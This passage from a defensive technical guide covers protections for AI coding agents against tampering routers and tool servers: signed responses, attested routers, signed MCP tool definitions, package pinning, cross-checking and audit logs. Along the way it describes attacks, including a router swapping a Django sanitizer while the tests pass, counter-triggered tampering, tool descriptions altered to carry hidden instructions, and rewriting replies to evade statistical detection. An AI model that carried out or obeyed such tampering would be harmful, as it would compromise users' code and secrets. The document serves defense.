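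A sandbox limits the damage from a command that gets through. *Router-Side Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends setting Codex to write only inside the project folder and to request approval for riskier actions. Blocking network access as well would make it harder to send stolen data out, but it would interrupt any task that needed to download something.

Neither control helps much if the harm is in the code the agent is supposed to write. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a real bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The model's correct fix left in place a function that makes untrusted text safe to display. A hostile router replaced it with one that skips this step, which opened the site to attack. Claude Code applied the change inside the project folder, where it had permission to write, and all the unit tests passed.

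In a repeat of this kind of attack on 60 cases drawn from Django bugs, a hidden security test failed in 69.0% of cases, compared with 10.5% without tampering. A policy engine that inspected the altered code flagged none of it. Stopping such a change requires knowing that the code differs from what the model wrote.

### A signature from the model provider

The simplest way to be sure of that is to connect to the provider without a router. Codex does so by default, and Vaughan notes that a project's own settings file can't redirect its model traffic, so downloading a hostile project won't add a router without the user noticing. A direct connection eliminates any request counter in a router, but the user loses the lower prices, automatic fallback or regional access the router offered.

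For users who keep the router, Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their responses. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool call and its arguments, the reason the reply ended, and a random value chosen by the client. Luo and colleagues built a working version called sign-c, which operates as follows:

1. A small program on the user's machine signs each request and sends it through the router.
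2. A gateway at the provider's end checks that signature and passes the request to the model.
3. The gateway extracts the parts of the reply that determine what the agent does, namely the tool calls in order, with their names and arguments, and the reason the reply ended.
4. It computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of those parts and another of the request. It then signs both hashes together with the session and turn numbers.
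5. The user's program computes the hashes again from the reply it received and checks the signature. It releases the tool call to the agent only if everything matches.

If the router changes a command on request 51, the hashes no longer match. If it resends an honest reply from request 50, the turn number is wrong. Removing the signature doesn't work either, because the user's program already has a record that this provider signs its replies. The router can still withhold a reply, but the user would notice.

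The user's program must get the provider's public key without relying on the router, which could otherwise substitute its own. The program can fetch the key directly from the provider's website or come with it already installed. A preinstalled key is safe only if the router's operator didn't supply the program.

The main design problem was choosing what to sign. Honest routers often reorder fields or change spacing, so checking a signature over the exact text would reject many honest replies. Sign-c ignores those changes. It rejected every tampered reply in the coding tests and none of 694 honest replies in another test. The researchers didn't test replies that a router had reassembled from a stream or converted between providers' formats.

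The checks added about 3 milliseconds to a model call that typically took 17.8 seconds. This shows that the method is practical, but the researchers ran the signing gateway themselves, so it isn't evidence that a provider has adopted it.

A signature also doesn't show that a tool call is safe. If a backdoored model produces a harmful command, the gateway will still sign it. Signing alone doesn't stop a router from copying secrets, although sign-c has an optional encryption layer that hides message contents from the router.

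### Does any provider sign its responses?

When Liu and colleagues published their study in April 2026, they knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. In August, Flores (2026) wrote in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* that responses arrive without any verifiable statement of their origin. In October, Crosley still described signing as something providers had yet to offer.

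Among the major providers, Anthropic comes closest to signing model output so that users can verify it. Its documentation shows a signature on the model's thinking but none on the text of its answer, and Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* (2026) reports that tool calls are unsigned too. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that the signature lets the API confirm that Claude produced the thinking when a client sends it back, but the user can't use it to check a command.

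Several smaller hosts do sign responses, though a user has to look closely at what they cover:

- Phala issues signed receipts that cover the exact request and response. The client first verifies the host's protected hardware and signing keys, then compares the receipt with what it sent and received.
- EigenCloud's *Verify Signature* describes a signature over the model's name, the prompt and the "content" fields of the reply. Tool calls have a separate field in the widely used OpenAI format, so this signature may not cover them.
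- 0G's *Verifiable Execution* describes a router that checks the signature for the customer and returns a yes or no. A hostile router could always return yes, so customers who distrust the router must do the check themselves.

Streaming causes a further problem, because a signature over a complete reply can't exist until the reply ends. NanoGPT, which documents receipts from the host RedPill, warns that a client can't verify a stream that is cut off. An agent that starts running a tool call before the stream ends would act before it could check the signature.

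Flores proposes a standard that would use two signatures for a streamed reply. The first covers the provider's identity, the model's name and the request, so the client can check those before showing anything. The second comes at the end and covers the full text. Unlike sign-c, this design signs the exact text, so harmless reformatting by a router would make verification fail. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard.

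### Routers that can prove what software they run

Xie and colleagues designed their protected router, AEGIS, for providers that don't sign anything. It relies on an enclave, a part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running inside. The process has five steps:

1. The operator publishes the source code that handles messages, signs the release and records it in a public log.
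2. The user, or the user's coding agent, reviews the code and builds it. The user's software then stores a hash of the result.
3. At the start of a session, that software sends the router a new random number. The hardware returns an attestation containing the number, a hash of the program now running and a hash of the connection's security certificate.
4. The user's software checks the hardware maker's signature and compares all three values with the ones it expects. It sends the request only if they match.
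5. The program in the enclave forwards the request to a provider on a fixed list and returns the reply unchanged.

The researchers tried the router study's four types of attack, including an injection that activates only when a trigger condition is met. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. The enclave program also keeps no information between requests, so it cannot keep a count of them.

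AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request and 183 milliseconds to a 4 MB one. Reviewing the code takes more effort, although the trusted part is only 851 lines long. Claude Code found all ten flaws planted in test code, and Codex found eight.

The review is essential because an attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is harmless. A program that altered every 20th reply could pass the same hardware check if nobody read its code. AEGIS also assumes that the enclave hardware is sound and that the provider is honest. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, which may be enough to reconstruct some of the text.

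Signed responses require the provider's cooperation, while an attested router requires the operator's. An operator who wants to tamper with replies has no reason to install AEGIS, so it protects only customers who refuse to use routers without it.

### Fixing the version of a tool

Signatures can also protect a tool's description. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP in which the tool's provider signs a definition containing its name, description, input and output formats, version and permissions. The user's client then does the following:

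1. It checks the signature against the provider's public key.
2. It compares the version and a hash of the definition with the ones the user approved earlier.
3. If either has changed, it asks the user to approve the tool again. For an older version, the client can instead apply a rule to allow it, warn the user or block it.

This would have caught the attack in the WhatsApp demonstration, in which a server changed an approved tool's description. The client would have asked for approval again, but the user would still have had to notice the hidden instructions.

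Checking a tool's signed definition for changes would not stop a remote server that has always contained a request counter, because the definition stays the same when the attack begins. The signature also stays valid, because the attacker is the provider who signed it.

Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. The hash would reveal a new field or function. But a server can return a false share price in the format the contract specifies, so the hash would stay the same.

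Pinning a local package, which means installing one exact version and refusing automatic updates, gives stronger protection because it keeps the code from changing as well as the description. Pinning a clean version of postmark-mcp would have kept out the line that copied emails. Pinning doesn't remove a counter already in the package, so someone still has to read the code. It also delays security fixes until the user updates.

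A remote server could in principle run in an enclave and attest to its code, as AEGIS does. A reviewer might then find the request counter before anyone used the tool. Attesting a model host doesn't cover the tool's server, since agent tools and MCP servers "remain separate trust boundaries," as Phala notes.

### Asking two independent sources

An agent can also ask two sources the same question and compare the answers. This works best for facts that have one correct value. If a tool server returned the wrong company's share price, a second financial data service would give a different figure, whether the false one came on the first call or the 51st. A disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong, so the agent would need a third source or a person to decide.

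Comparing every answer roughly doubles the number of calls, and the agent can't safely duplicate an action such as a payment. Some uncompromised sources also return slightly different prices, perhaps because one updates later. If the agent ignores differences below 1%, an attacker can falsify prices by less than that without being detected.

Replies from a language model are much harder to compare, because two honest replies to the same request often differ. In a hypothetical example, a router with D = 50 and k = 20 handles 1,000 requests, and a second router handles copies of them. If the comparison flags all 48 attacks but also 10% of the 952 honest replies, it will raise about 95 false alarms, and only about a third of all alarms will be real. If it flags 1% of the honest replies instead, it will raise about 10 false alarms, and about five in six alarms will be real.

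Statistical tests can compare many replies at once, but a careful attacker can make these tests less effective. Luo and colleagues used a test that checks whether two sets of replies seem to come from the same model. When the router asked the model to rewrite the text around a tampered tool call, the test detected only 54.2% of tampered runs. The rewriting roughly doubled the tokens used on each tampered turn, so a customer who can see the provider's bills might notice the attack there.

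The routes must also be independent, because two resellers may buy access from the same hostile aggregator without the customer knowing. A direct connection as the second route avoids this problem, but a team that can connect directly may not need the router.

### Keeping a record

An append-only log, where software can add entries but not change old ones, helps after an attack. The log that Liu and colleagues tested stores each request and response, the router's address, details of the encrypted connection and a hash of the raw response. According to Crosley, an entry takes about 1.26 KB, so a team making 150 model calls a day would add roughly 190 KB daily.

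If a developer discovers that a command installed the wrong package, the team can search the log for that package, find every session that received it, and see which passwords or keys passed through the router. The gaps between altered replies may also reveal the attack's period. Crosley advises removing secrets from the entries and storing the log where the router can't reach it.

The log contains only what the router delivered, so the team can't tell from the log alone which replies the router changed. Someone has to recognize one altered reply first. If the provider signed its responses, the team could store the signatures and recheck every entry later. Teams that use receipts would have to save them promptly, because NanoGPT found that RedPill's receipts had disappeared within a day.

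### Matching controls to the location of the counter

The table shows what each control can do, depending on where the attacker keeps the count or the delayed instruction. "Later actions" means the control can't detect a false tool result but may stop a harmful command the agent issues because of it.

| Control | API router | Remote tool server | Local tool server | Model | Memory or text the agent reads |
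|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | Blocks actions its rules cover | Later actions | Later actions | Blocks actions its rules cover | Blocks actions its rules cover |
| Permission prompt | Helps if the user spots the change | Later actions | Later actions | Helps if the user spots the harm | Helps if the user spots the harm |
| Sandbox | Limits damage | Later actions | Limits damage if the server runs inside it | Limits damage | Limits damage |
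| Direct connection to the provider | Removes the router | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Provider-signed responses | Detect altered tool calls | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Attested router | Prevents tampering if the code is sound | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Signed tool definitions | No effect | Detect a changed definition | Detect a changed definition | No effect | Detect changed tool descriptions only |
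| Pinned package | No effect | No effect | Blocks later code changes, keeps an existing counter | No effect | No effect |
| Second source | Helps where honest replies agree | Detects false facts | Detects false facts | Helps if the second source uses another model | Detects false facts if the agent rechecks them |
| Append-only log | Helps trace affected requests | Helps trace affected requests | Traces replies, but not the server's hidden actions | Helps trace affected requests | Helps trace the text if the log includes it |
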